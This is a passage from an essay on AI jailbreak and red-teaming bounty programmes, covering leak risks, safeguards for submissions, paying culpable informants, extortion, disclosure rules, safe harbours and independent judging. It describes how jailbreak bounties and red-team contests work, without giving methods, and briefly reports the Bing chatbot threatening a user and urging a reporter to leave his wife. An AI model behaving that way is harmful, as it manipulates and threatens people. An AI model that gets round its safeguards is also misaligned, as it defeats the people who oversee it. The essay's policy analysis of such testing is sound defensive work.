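OpenAI rewarded uniqueness, which makes sense if the aim is to learn something new. But attackers are least likely to think of the most unusual ideas on their own, so q is low and a leak does the most damage. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of thinking of a plan (q), and describing it to OpenAI gives a 30% chance of a defence (f). Then q × f is 0.6%, and the contest increases the danger if the chance of a leak is higher than that. Grading entries on the scale of damage also encourages people to make their plans more harmful.

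An idea can also leak more easily than a jailbreak, because one sentence may be enough to pass it on. OpenAI had promised to publish "novel ideas and entries", but its results page gives only a one-line title for each of nine winning ideas, such as causing a financial crisis or keeping people from getting medical care. The titles give the subject but not the method, which seems a sensible compromise.

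OpenAI says the contest helped it find new types of risk to test for, but outsiders can't check this from the titles. A safer contest would award most of the marks for the proposed defence and tell entrants not to build a proof of concept unless the organiser asked for one.

### Ways to limit the harm

OpenAI sets the questions for its bounty hunters. If hunters could choose their own, each would have a reason to look for the most alarming answer possible. A company that sets the questions can choose ones that test whether the safeguards work without asking for the most dangerous details. It also knows roughly what the answers will contain, so it can prepare to grade and store them safely. But a model may fail badly on a question that nobody thought to include.

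A **proxy task** is a harmless task that needs the same ability as a harmful one. For example, the agents in Gray Swan's contests leaked the files of invented patients, and a hacking test can use a simulated network. Proxy tasks are harder to design for jailbreaks, because safeguards don't normally block harmless requests. But a company could train a test version of its filter to block something harmless, such as mustard recipes, and pay hunters to extract them. A leaked answer would then endanger nobody. For the result to be useful, the company would have to check that the filter blocks mustard recipes about as well as it blocks instructions for making mustard gas.

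**Vetting.** OpenAI's short application form is a fairly light check. For tests of unreleased models, Levermore proposes checking applicants for criminal records and past leaks of confidential information. Vetting keeps out some careless or malicious people, but also some talented ones. The HackerOne case shows that the people who handle reports need vetting as much as bounty hunters do, and that ordinary checks can miss someone who later turns dishonest.

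**Restricted storage.** A company can keep submissions on a separate system, let only a few people read them and log each access. It can also delete the dangerous answers after grading, since engineers need only the jailbreak to repair the safeguard. Deleting the jailbreaks too would be safer, but then the company couldn't retest them on its next model. As a compromise, it can encrypt them and have a program run them, so that staff see only whether each one worked.

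**Testing before release.** Anthropic's August 2024 bounty covered a safeguard that no public model used yet. Attackers can't exploit a flaw in a product that isn't available, so a leaked report does little harm if the company fixes the flaw before release. But the method may still work on other companies' models.

Anthropic's standing bounty also covers jailbreaks that are already circulating publicly. Attackers can find these without help, so q is close to 1, and reporting them reveals almost nothing new, so l is close to zero. Even a small chance of a fix makes such a reward worthwhile, and the hunter doesn't have to create anything dangerous to earn it.

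## Is it acceptable to pay people who may have done wrong?

Some people know about an AI danger because they broke a rule or helped create the danger. Paying them can still be right if the information protects others and the payment doesn't make the wrongdoing worthwhile. Paying for silence is wrong if it leaves people exposed to a danger they could have guarded against.

Critics of these payments often treat four different people as if they were one:

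| Recipient | Example | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A hunter who broke the terms of service but harmed nobody | A student jailbreaks a chatbot at home and reports it the same day | Pay the normal bounty |
| A person who threatens to publish or sell a finding unless paid | Someone demands $100,000 not to post a universal jailbreak | Refuse, fix the flaw and tell the police |
| An employee who took part in what they report | An engineer helps to delete an alarming test result, then tells a regulator | Pay a reduced award, or nothing to whoever planned it |
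| A person who had a duty to report anyway | A government tester finds a dangerous capability | Pay a salary but no award |

### Breaking the terms of service

The student broke a promise to the company, so the company can forgive the breach. If the student had first posted the jailbreak on a forum or tested a scam on real people, the company could not forgive that on the victims' behalf.

The student probably hasn't committed a crime either. The main US law on computer fraud punishes people who get into a computer without permission, for example with a stolen password, but the student used an ordinary account. Since 2022 the Justice Department has also had a policy of not charging people for good-faith security research. A company could still sue, so hunters want a safe harbour before they start.

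### Uber's $100,000 payment

In October 2016, hackers got into a private account where Uber kept its code. They found login keys there and used them to download the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people. They then demanded a large payment to delete the data, and Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty programme.

According to the appeals court opinion in *USA v. Sullivan* (McKeown, 2025), Uber's security chief, Joseph Sullivan, then helped to draft an NDA that called the break-in "research" and left out that the hackers had taken data. The hackers signed it under false names, and again under their real names once Uber had identified them.

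The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating Uber over a very similar 2014 breach, and Sullivan had testified to it about how Uber encrypted data. Nobody told the FTC about the new breach. Sullivan approved further statements that Uber's stored data was encrypted, although some of what the hackers took was not. He told the chief executive, but not the general counsel, about the agreement. In 2017 a new chief executive discovered that Sullivan had misled him about the breach, fired Sullivan and made the breach public.

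One of the hackers pleaded guilty in 2019. A jury later convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of *misprision of a felony*, which means concealing a serious crime one knows about. In May 2023 the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 200 hours of community service and a $50,000 fine (Anderson, *9th Circuit panel skeptical of appeal by ex-Uber security chief*, 2024). Prosecutors had wanted 15 months in jail, but the judge refused because no earlier case was like this one. The appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025 and amended its opinion that November. The Supreme Court declined to review the case on 29 June 2026 (MLex, *Former Uber security officer denied US high court review of conviction*, 2026).

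Sullivan had argued that the NDA authorised the hackers' access after the fact, so there was no longer a felony to conceal. The court answered that authorisation depends on having permission at the time of access. McKeown gives two practical reasons. If a company could change its permission retroactively, it could turn a researcher's authorised test into a crime the next day. Hackers could also steal data, demand a ransom and insist that the company rewrite its bounty rules to clear them.

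The case supports a fairly narrow rule that a company can't use a bounty to legalise a crime after the fact or hide it from investigators. The court did not hold that paying hackers is a crime in itself, and it left open whether a bounty programme can authorise people in advance to enter protected computers. If someone steals an AI company's customer conversations or an unreleased model, the company can't make the theft lawful by calling it red teaming, and it must still make any disclosures to regulators that the law requires.

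### Bradley Birkenfeld's $104 million

Bradley Birkenfeld worked for the Swiss bank UBS in Geneva and spent five years recruiting rich Americans as clients. He helped one of them, a property developer, hide $200 million abroad and evade $7.2 million in tax, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former UBS Banker Sentenced to 40 Months*. He once smuggled a client's diamonds in a tube of toothpaste.

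Birkenfeld said he learned in 2005 that the bank's advice was illegal, and complained to its compliance office without result. In 2007 he went to the US authorities. UBS eventually paid $780 million to avoid prosecution and handed over data on more than 4,500 American clients. Over 14,000 others then joined a tax amnesty, which helped recover more than $5 billion, according to *Whistle-Blower Awarded $104 Million by I.R.S* (Kocieniewski, 2012). That is almost 50 times Birkenfeld's award.

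But he had withheld information about his own part and his biggest client. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2008, and a judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison, ten more than prosecutors had recommended. The chief prosecutor said the government would probably never have discovered the fraud without him. The prosecutor also said the banker would probably not have been charged if he had confessed everything on the first day. Woolner's *Ex-Banker Begins 3-Year Prison Term Wondering Why* reports that one of the banker's lawyers called this preposterous, though another had conceded in court that the banker had not been entirely candid.

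The UBS whistleblower Bradley Birkenfeld left prison in August 2012. Six weeks later the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, awarded him $104 million. It called his information "exceptional in both its breadth and depth", according to the Los Angeles Times' *IRS awards UBS whistleblower Bradley Birkenfeld $104 million* (2012). Some federal officials had urged the IRS to pay him nothing. Many lawyers feared that refusing to pay him would scare off other informants.

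Birkenfeld's case supports the rule that a government can punish someone for a crime and separately pay them for exposing it. Another informant also pleaded guilty, in a money-laundering conspiracy, and then cooperated. In *Whistleblower 21276-13W v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (Jacobs, 2017), the US Tax Court relied on its earlier calculation that he and his wife were together owed about $17.8 million.

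### Who planned it?

Under *Internal Revenue Code § 7623*, the IRS may reduce an award to someone who "planned and initiated" the wrongdoing, and must deny it if that person was convicted for that role. The IRS paid Birkenfeld despite his conviction, so it presumably did not consider him to have been convicted for planning and initiating the wrongdoing.

Other programmes draw the line elsewhere:

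| US programme | What a participant can get | Who gets nothing |
|---|---|---|
| IRS awards | Usually 15% to 30% of the money collected, less any reduction | Planners convicted for that role |
| SEC awards | 10% to 30% of the money collected, within which guilt can lower the share | Anyone convicted of a related crime |
| Justice Department leniency for cartels | Immunity for the first company to confess | A company that forced others to join or clearly led the cartel |

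Under the SEC's rule, a conviction like Birkenfeld's rules out any award, but participants who haven't been convicted can still receive large ones. In 2021 the agency paid $36 million to someone who had taken part in the scheme and waited more than five years to report it, according to Alston & Bird's *SEC Awards $36 Million to Culpable Whistleblower* (2021). In an earlier case it set the award at 20% because of the whistleblower's guilt and delay. Proskauer Rose's *SEC Reduces Whistleblower Bounty Based on Culpability and Delayed Reporting* notes that the SEC didn't explain what the person had done. Withholding those details protects the whistleblower's identity, but it also prevents other accomplices from estimating how much they would receive for coming forward.

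The SEC's (2011) rules give whistleblowers no amnesty. They also stop people who planned the wrongdoing from profiting directly by reporting it. When the agency calculates an award, it excludes fines on the whistleblower and fines on a company whose liability rests mainly on what the whistleblower directed, planned or initiated.

People have long disagreed about how widely to define "planner". A senator promoting the False Claims Act in 1863 defended setting "a rogue to catch a rogue", and in 1988 Congress limited the awards that people who had planned the fraud could receive. In 2010 the IRS told its staff that people who merely advised on a scheme might count as planners. Three whistleblower advocates, Radack, Coleman-Adebayo and Green (2011), objected in *IRM Factors For Determining Planned and Initiated Under The IRS Whistleblower Law* that Congress had meant only the principal architects,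 and that the wider definition would drive away the insiders who knew most.

The government partly agreed. The IRS's *Awards for Information Relating to Detecting Underpayments of Tax* (2014) still allows for several planners in one scheme and reduces awards more for larger roles, but it spares junior staff who act under a supervisor's direction. An AI programme could do the same, so that a junior engineer who deleted a test result on a manager's orders would keep most of the award, while the manager whose idea it was would lose most or all of it.

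### People who had to report anyway

The 2014 tax rules also exclude federal employees who had a legal duty to disclose what they knew. If a government tester could collect an award for reporting a dangerous capability, the public would pay twice for the same work, and the tester would have a reason to leave the finding out of the official report and submit it as a tip.

A duty to tell one's manager is different from a duty to tell the government. Suppose a company's safety tester reports an alarming result to the head of research, as the job requires, and the head of research hides it. Reporting it to a regulator goes beyond the tester's job and carries a risk that the salary doesn't compensate for, so an award is reasonable.

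### Rewards for people who don't deserve them

Critics of the SEC's whistleblower programme say it enriches fraudsters. When the agency was writing its rules, a group of senior executives and the American Bar Association asked it to exclude more people who had taken part in wrongdoing from rewards. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Should Culpable Whistleblowers Be Eligible for Rewards?* (2023) counters that a stricter rule would leave fewer potential informants, so the authorities would discover some misconduct later or never.

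The critics are right that Birkenfeld did not morally deserve $104 million. But the government paid him for information that ended an ongoing fraud, and it had already punished his conduct by sending him to prison. It is much harder to defend paying an accomplice for information the authorities would soon have had anyway.

So the argument depends on how often accomplices know things that innocent people don't. In the sample of 30 famous cases that Beri and Baker studied, six to ten of the whistleblowers (20% to 33%) were complicit. At least 27 of the 30 knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, so at least 17 well-informed whistleblowers were not complicit. Accomplices are useful witnesses but not usually the only ones, though at an AI company they might be. If the only four engineers who saw a dangerous test result all signed a false report about it, a ban on paying accomplices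 would exclude every witness.

An accomplice deserves a smaller award than an innocent colleague but needs a larger one to come forward, because reporting may lead to prosecution. Suppose an engineer expects to lose $1 million in earnings by reporting and would need another $3 million to accept being prosecuted. If half of such reports lead to an award, the award must be at least $8 million ($4 million ÷ 0.5). A promise of immunity would lower the minimum to $2 million ($1 million ÷ 0.5).

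Immunity can therefore replace much of the money, and cartel leniency programs rely on it entirely. But the public loses something when a guilty person goes unpunished. A reasonable compromise is to offer immunity only for a full and immediate confession. Birkenfeld could have had roughly that deal, according to his prosecutor.

### Sharing the blame

Another objection is that whoever pays a wrongdoer becomes complicit in the wrong. A payment can't have caused something that happened before anyone offered it, so the IRS bears no blame for what Birkenfeld did at UBS. But a payer can share the blame if the payment helps conceal a crime, as Uber's did, or encourages new ones. A fund that promised $1 million for any AI company's secret files would be partly to blame for the resulting thefts, even if some of the files exposed real dangers. The recipient can also use the money to commit another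 crime, which is a serious worry if the recipient is a criminal gang but hardly a worry if the recipient is a student.

A standing reward for accomplices could also encourage people to join in wrongdoing. An employee might help to hide a test result for a $200,000 bonus, expecting to report it later for $3 million. Reducing awards for planners doesn't fully solve this, because the employee planned nothing. A programme can also deduct whatever the person earned from the wrongdoing, and reduce the award further for each month they took part knowing it was wrong.

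In *Snitching* (2009), the legal scholar Alexandra Natapoff argues that criminal informants used by American police have strong reasons to lie, and that officials may overlook their further crimes to keep getting information. These risks are smaller for whistleblower awards when the evidence is documents and the informant reports only once. An AI regulator that kept an accomplice in place for a year to collect more evidence would face both risks and let the danger continue.

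### Fairness to people who were never paid

Daniel Kokotajlo risked his OpenAI equity so that he could speak freely, and no reward programme paid him for it. If a colleague had helped to deceive investors and then reported it, the SEC could in principle have paid that colleague millions. Some bankers at UBS may also have refused to work with tax evaders, so they would have learned less about the scheme and had less information to sell.

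This is unfair, but refusing to pay accomplices wouldn't give honest people anything. It would be better to pay honest people too. A programme could give innocent whistleblowers the highest percentage and let people who disclosed before it existed apply for a smaller award. Companies can similarly pay people who reported a flaw for free before a bounty opened. These late payments buy no new information about the old danger, but they may persuade people that future disclosures will be rewarded.

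Some people would refuse the money, or feel that it made what they had done less honorable. They should be able to decline it or give it away without losing legal protection.

### Colleagues as informants

Rewards also give people a reason to watch one another. Extinction Bounties, a website that promotes fine-insured bounties on dangerous AI research, presents this as a benefit. Its section headed "No One to Trust" includes the question "Can you trust your co-worker, your intern, your boss?" The site predicts that secrecy would become so costly that laboratories would choose openness and caution.

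That might work against a laboratory whose whole purpose was illegal, but safety in an ordinary AI company depends partly on people admitting mistakes. An engineer who accidentally switches off a filter should be able to tell the team without worrying that someone will report it for money. The website also suggests leaving the definition of a violation "a little fuzzy", which would make the problem worse because people wouldn't know which mistakes might bankrupt them.

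Loyalty to colleagues is a good reason to keep quiet about an awkward remark or an honest error, but not about a hidden danger, because the people who would suffer are outside the group and never agreed to the risk. A reward programme can therefore pay only for serious violations that someone has deliberately concealed. An engineer who promptly reported the filter mistake would then have nothing to fear from an informant.

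### Where a bounty becomes extortion

Philosophers and lawyers have long discussed the *paradox of blackmail*. It is usually legal to reveal an embarrassing fact about someone, and legal to ask them for money, but it is a crime to demand money to keep the fact secret. Similarly, publishing a flaw may be lawful, and so is asking for a bounty, but a hunter who says "pay me or I publish" may be committing extortion.

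Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), asks whether the person who pays ends up better off than if the other person had never existed. Uber got only a promise to delete data that the hackers had stolen, so it would have been better off if they had stayed away. A company that pays for a jailbreak report learns about a weakness that would have been there anyway. Nozick also allows people to charge for what they give up by staying silent, such as an author's lost royalties. On that view, a bounty hunter could fairly ask for compensation when an NDA stops them from building a reputation on their work.

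James Lindgren argues instead, in *Unraveling the Paradox of Blackmail* (1984), that blackmailers bargain with leverage that belongs to other people. This explanation fits the Uber case well. The 600,000 people whose details the hackers took had the strongest interest in knowing about the theft, and the FTC had an interest in investigating it. The hackers and Uber traded away both interests for $100,000. Lindgren's explanation also covers a case that Nozick's handles less easily, in which a hunter gives the company useful information about a real flaw but still demands money for hiding it from the public.

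A legitimate bounty differs from extortion and hush money in who set the terms, whether there is a threat, and whether the deal hides the danger from those at risk.

| Situation | Who sets the terms | Threat? | Hidden from those at risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hunter claims a published bounty, and the company fixes the flaw | The company, in advance | No | Only until the fix, if the rules allow publication |
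| A hunter reports a flaw and asks whether there is a reward | The company, afterwards | No | Depends on the company |
| A hunter says they will publish in 90 days, paid or not | Nobody, as no payment is involved | No | Only until publication |
| A hunter says they will publish tomorrow unless paid | The hunter | Yes | Yes, if the company pays for silence |
| Uber's payment in 2016 | The hackers and Uber, after the theft | Yes | Yes |

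Setting a deadline for publication becomes a threat to get money only if paying would change what the hunter does. A hunter who will publish on 1 March whatever happens is practising coordinated disclosure, but one who will cancel publication for $50,000 is selling silence. A hunter may also explain that a broker pays more for such flaws and ask the company to reconsider its prices. But threatening to sell a jailbreak that helps with biological weapons uses the safety of strangers as leverage, even if the hunter calls it a competing offer.

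When the threat concerns a jailbreak, the company can usually make it less valuable by blocking the method. A stolen model is harder, because the company can't patch the thief's copy or check that the thief has deleted it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the thief will publish the model if the company refuses to pay, and a 20% chance if it pays. Suppose also that each payment encourages an average of *n* further thefts, and that the company pays every time. The expected number of leaks is then

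0.2 × (1 + n + n² + …) = 0.2 ÷ (1 − n)

as long as *n* is below 1. If refusing encourages no further thefts, paying leads to fewer leaks only when *n* is below 0.6. At *n* = 0.7, paying would lead to about 0.67 leaks, compared with 0.5 from refusing. These numbers are invented, but the calculation shows why paying can be tempting in a single case and still be a bad policy.

Concealment can make a payment wrong even when nobody has made a threat. Suppose an AI company offers a bounty hunter $50,000 never to mention that its agents have been leaking customers' files, and the hunter gladly agrees. Customers who don't know about the leak can't respond by changing their passwords or no longer using the agents. The company should tell them, and any regulator the law requires it to notify, whether or not it pays the hunter.

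## Who should judge the findings, and what may the public learn?

In most AI bounties, the company whose product is being tested writes the questions, chooses the testers, judges the answers, sets the payment and decides what the public may learn. Outsiders can't check whether it does all this honestly. The most useful remedies are an outside judge and the right for testers to publish basic facts about what they found. Neither requires revealing how to break a model, but few AI companies' bounties offer them.

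### What a company can do with each power

Whoever writes a bounty's rules decides which harms count. In 2021 Twitter offered $7,000 in prizes to people who found bias in the software that cropped pictures on its site. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) explains that an entry scored higher if the harm affected more users. Critics objected that this discouraged people from looking for harms to small groups, such as transgender people. The software was also a fairly safe target, since Twitter had already published its own study of the bias and partly stopped using the software. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that the public rarely has a say in what makes a winning entry in such contests.

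A company that chooses its testers can avoid its harshest critics without censoring them. Longpre and colleagues reported in 2024 that researchers had a strong impression that knowing people at OpenAI helped them get into its access programmes. Applicants without connections sometimes heard nothing. OpenAI also runs a network of outside red teamers and decides whom to call on for each job, so a member who wants more work has a reason not to annoy the company. Some members work as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

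The company that judges a report also pays for it, so it saves money by rejecting it. Outsiders could audit these decisions by checking a random sample of rejected reports. Suppose a company rejects 200 reports in a year, and an independent reviewer checks 40 of them at random. If six of the 40 (15%) deserved payment, the company probably rejected about 30 valid reports in total.

An outside panel can also settle individual disputes. Longpre and colleagues' paper on FLARE-AI describes a trial at the hacker convention DEF CON in 2024. Participants received a document setting out what a model was meant to do, then submitted statistical evidence that it did something else. An independent panel ruled on disagreements. Because the document was issued before the reports came in, the organisers couldn't easily dismiss a flaw as intended behaviour.

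### The Bing chatbot and lost warnings

Microsoft released an AI chatbot for its Bing search engine in February 2023. Within days, users and journalists published conversations in which the chatbot, also known as Sydney, threatened one user and urged a reporter to leave his wife. Akash Wasil, who was consulted for Levermore's study for Rethink Priorities, argued that publishing Sydney's failures did very little harm. It also got policymakers interested, and some invited AI safety researchers to discuss longer-term dangers.

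Levermore fears that private bounties would suppress warnings like these. If Microsoft had offered $500 for each alarming conversation, on condition that the finder told nobody else, some users would have taken the money, leaving policymakers with less information even though Microsoft had the same amount. Levermore concludes that a bounty that suppresses enough public warnings could do more harm than good.

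The evidence for this is thin because it comes from one person's account of how policymakers reacted. A bounty also wouldn't have silenced the journalists, whose job is to publish. Levermore adds that bounties probably suppress fewer warnings than audits or hired red teaming do, because an open contest attracts many strangers with no contract or personal tie to the company.

The argument is also stronger for some findings than for others. The Bing conversations were alarming, but nobody could learn from them how to hurt anyone. With a biology jailbreak, the prompt and the answer may both be dangerous, and most readers couldn't judge them anyway.

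### The companies' case for secrecy

Companies have good reasons to keep a working jailbreak secret. They need time to block it, it may also work on other companies' models, and the answers it draws out may contain dangerous instructions. For ordinary security flaws, Anthropic's policy says it supports researchers' right to publish and asks "only to coordinate on the timing", CyberScoop reports. Its jailbreak bounty has stricter terms, which require permission to publish even after a fix.

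These reasons justify hiding the method, but not hiding that a jailbreak exists or how long the company took to respond. An NDA that covers everything can protect the public by stopping a dangerous prompt from spreading, but it can also stop the prompt's finder from revealing that the company ignored the report for eight months, which doesn't protect the public.

Companies that run bounty platforms are poorly placed to decide whether a finding may become public, because they depend on their clients for income and tend to favour them. Kenway, François and colleagues (2022), in *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms?*, a report for the Algorithmic Justice League, found that platforms typically give their clients the right not to disclose findings.

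### What could be published without the method

The report recommends guaranteeing "some form of public disclosure", according to AIhub's *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms?* (2022). There are several ways to do that for jailbreaks:

| What becomes public | What people learn | Help for attackers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of findings, their severity and the time to fix them | Whether the safeguards are improving and how fast the company acts | Very little | Misleading without the hours of testing |
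| A summary without the method | Which model failed and what kind of help it gave | A little, because it shows that a jailbreak exists | Outsiders can't check it |
| All entries, with dangerous details removed | What testers found, in their own words | Some, if the editor misses a detail | Takes expert time |
| Everything, after a deadline | The full finding | A lot, if the method still works | The company may not have fixed it |

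Counts need to come with the hours of testing. If testers find jailbreaks at a steady average rate of r per hour, the chance of finding none in n hours is

e^(−r × n)

This chance falls to 5% when r × n is about 3. If testers find nothing in 3,000 hours, as in Anthropic's first test of its filters, the true rate is probably below one per 1,000 hours. If they find nothing in 60 hours, the rate could still be as high as one per 20 hours. A company could announce "no universal jailbreaks found" in both cases. Even the 3,000-hour result is reassuring only if the testers were as skilled as the likely attackers.

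Levermore favours publishing all entries by default. Judges would withhold only those too dangerous to release, and would explain each decision publicly. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 similarly included examples of dangerous prompts and answers with some details removed. But Levermore warns that selective publication gives companies an excuse to withhold embarrassing entries, so an outside judge should decide what is too dangerous.

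In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour that would let researchers publish after an agreed period, usually 90 days, unless publication broke the law. Twitter's contest also let entrants publish after a set time without asking permission. This rule worked well for findings about bias in image cropping, but a biology jailbreak may still work after 90 days, on the same model or on another company's.

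A tester could instead gain the right to publish in two stages. After 90 days, they could say which model they broke, when they reported the jailbreak and whether it still works. They could publish the method only when an outside judge agreed that doing so was safe. The NDA should also let testers speak at any time to other affected developers and to regulators, much as the SEC already requires of employees' agreements.

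Governments could also give companies a reason to be open. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes protections for companies that find their own violations through audits, report them promptly and correct them. Such a company could receive a lower penalty or none, except in certain serious cases.

### How far safe harbours have spread

If researchers are too frightened to look for dangerous capabilities, they will have no findings to publish. Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour with a legal part and a technical part. Under the legal part, a company would agree not to sue researchers, treat their research as authorised and, if someone else sued them, say publicly that they had acted in good faith.

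The technical safe harbour protects researchers' accounts. For example, an artist tested the image generator Midjourney and found that it reproduced existing visual works. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. Replacing accounts can quickly cost a researcher hundreds of dollars. The safe harbour would require a company to offer an appeal, restore accounts it had wrongly suspended, and allow research even when the results might hurt its interests.

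Longpre and colleagues argue that the protection would depend on what people do, so criminals could not keep it by calling themselves researchers if, for example, they sold a jailbreak. Universities or charities could also vouch for researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan already acts as a go-between for research on Meta's social media data. Longpre and colleagues concede that companies might accept only a few partners and leave out their critics.

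The same paper criticised Meta and Anthropic for reserving "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A promise not to sue gives researchers little protection if the company can decide afterwards that it doesn't apply. Even a good promise can't prevent a criminal prosecution, because the government decides whether to bring one. HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that the Justice Department's policy on good-faith security research doesn't necessarily cover all AI research.

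There has been some progress since then, but it has been uneven. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. Piao and colleagues examined companies' policies up to August 2025 and found some form of safe harbour in 67% of those that mentioned AI flaws and 18% of those that didn't. But very few of the policies accepted reports of jailbreaks, so many of these safe harbours probably protect only conventional security research.

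In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). Adopters promise not to take legal action, to make limited exceptions to their terms of service, and to support researchers if others sue them. The announcement did not name any adopters.

The promise covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If a hospital adopts it for a chatbot built on another company's model, a researcher who jailbreaks the chatbot would be safe from the hospital, but the model's developer could still ban or sue them. It is also unclear who would settle a dispute about good faith. For its older safe harbour, HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* advises both sides to look to common practice in security research, which leaves no one to decide between them.

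### One report for many developers

Developers rarely share reports with competitors, and strict NDAs make this worse. Someone who wins OpenAI's biology bounty apparently can't warn Anthropic or Google that the same prompt jailbreaks their models.

FLARE-AI, a system built by Longpre and colleagues, lets a person write one report and send it to everyone affected. The reporter first answers whether the flaw has already hurt anyone, whether someone could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the system directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise the form shows only the questions that fit the case. Six fields are required, and a reporter who knows more can fill in up to 30.

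The system then suggests recipients, such as the developers of the affected models, security agencies and public databases of AI incidents. The reporter chooses among them or downloads the report. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default and doesn't require the reporter's name. It produces files that the recipients' software can read, which should save them from copying details by hand. Several organisations have committed to connecting their systems to it.

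So far, the only evidence that FLARE-AI works comes from sessions held between June and August 2025. Security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found, and Longpre and colleagues fixed problems such as confusing terms and a missing "unknown" option. They have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. It also offers no payment and no way to settle disputes, so developers can still ignore the reports they receive.

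Sending a dangerous method to more recipients makes a leak more likely. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 4% with four recipients and 18% with 20. A reporter could reduce the risk by sending the method only to developers whose models it breaks and sending everyone else a short notice that leaves it out.

Shared reporting could also make payment fairer. For example, four affected developers could each contribute $12,500 to a $50,000 reward instead of waiting for another to pay. They would need to agree in advance on how to divide the cost, because otherwise each would have a reason to say the flaw was someone else's problem.

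### Who else could pay and judge?

Levermore's study discusses most of these options:

| Who runs the bounty | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Can give testers deep access and act on findings directly | Judges reports about its own product |
| A bounty platform | Already has the staff and software to handle reports | Knows less about AI, and depends on the companies under test |
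| An independent body | Has no product to protect | Needs donors and the developers' cooperation |
| A government office | Has a democratic mandate, and companies may trust it with secrets | Probably has less AI expertise than the companies |
| A pool of developers | One finding can improve several companies' models | Members all benefit from easy questions |

A judge is less independent if the developer can withdraw access to the model. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied 12 African evaluation projects and three joint tests by national AI safety institutes. They distinguished the power to design a test from control over the resources it needs, such as computers, funding and access to models. Evaluators who had only the power to design tests never achieved more than partial independence.

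In one joint test in 2025, for example, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud, translated test data into Kiswahili and helped with the analysis. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the work, and there is no record of Kenya running the models itself. The general finding is partly true by definition, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. It is still a useful warning for anyone who plans to judge a bounty using free access that the developer can withdraw.

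A contract can make it harder for a developer to withdraw an evaluator's access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends agreeing on access rights before a review begins, so that the developer can't restrict them when the evaluator finds something worrying. It also warns against giving developers too much control over evaluators' notes. A judge should be free to say that the evidence is insufficient. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) urges regulators to accept this as a valid result, because otherwise a company could get a passing grade by withholding information.

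The European Union's code of practice for advanced AI requires developers that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The code exempts models already shown to be comparably safe and developers that can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. The evaluators must follow strict confidentiality rules, so the code does more to improve the judging than to inform the public.

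Governments also have conflicts of interest when they judge findings. A minister who wants to attract AI companies may not welcome news that their models are unsafe, and a security agency may prefer to keep a useful attack secret for its own use. *Key Institutional Considerations* notes that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify than financial ones, which evaluators can disclose or avoid by stepping aside.

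The most promising arrangement may be to separate funding from judging. Suppose five developers each pay $1 million a year into a fund, however many flaws people find in their models. Rejecting a report would then save nobody money, as with Gray Swan's fixed prize pool. The judges would come from outside the industry, serve fixed terms and write the questions, so the developers couldn't agree on easy ones. A government office could store the dangerous details and hear appeals.

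Developers would have to give up some control to outside judges, and they may refuse unless a law or their customers require it. Outside judges would also respond more slowly than a company's own engineers, so the company should receive every report immediately and start on a fix while the judges decide what the report is worth.

### Who does the testing, and for what pay?

Kenway and colleagues describe pay for finding flaws as "ranging from nothing to uncertain to incomplete". Ellis and Stevens argue that a badly designed bounty can let companies keep releasing unfinished products and rely on workers in insecure jobs to find the faults. Their research included more than 40 interviews, according to SIWPS, a research institute at Columbia University.

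Some people who expose a problem get nothing for it. Many Twitter users complained in 2020 that the company's cropping software seemed racially biased. Their complaints led to an internal study and then to the contest, which neither paid nor credited them.

Defenders of bounties reply that nobody has to take part and that many people do so for reasons other than money. Levermore cites HackerOne surveys in which users ranked learning new skills above money. But HackerOne sells bounty programmes, and its surveys probably missed people who had already left because they needed a steady income. The answers also don't show that companies should pay users less.

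Another reply is that bounties let in people companies would never hire. Twitter's organisers said some entrants had no background in machine learning. But entrants had only a week and had to submit working code, which would have kept out most people with little free time or no programming skills. Kucenko and colleagues found five bias bounties. American organisations ran all five, and one accepted only people based in the United States. Kucenko and colleagues recommend lowering the technical requirements. Kenway and colleagues similarly warn against valuing technical skill so highly that people from other fields, or from the communities an AI system harms, can't take part.

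Testers' backgrounds matter for finding dangerous capabilities as well as bias. A nurse or a farmer may notice a dangerous answer that a programmer would miss, and a model that refuses a request in English may comply in another language. Organisers still have to vet testers for the most hazardous questions, but they can vet people who work outside technology or live outside the United States.

Companies could also pay for serious attempts that fail. If 100 approved testers each worked 20 hours at $30 an hour, the fees would total $60,000, on top of any prizes. Each tester would write down what they tried and how long it took. If nobody found a jailbreak, the company could report 2,000 documented hours of testing, which would suggest a rate below about one jailbreak per 670 hours.
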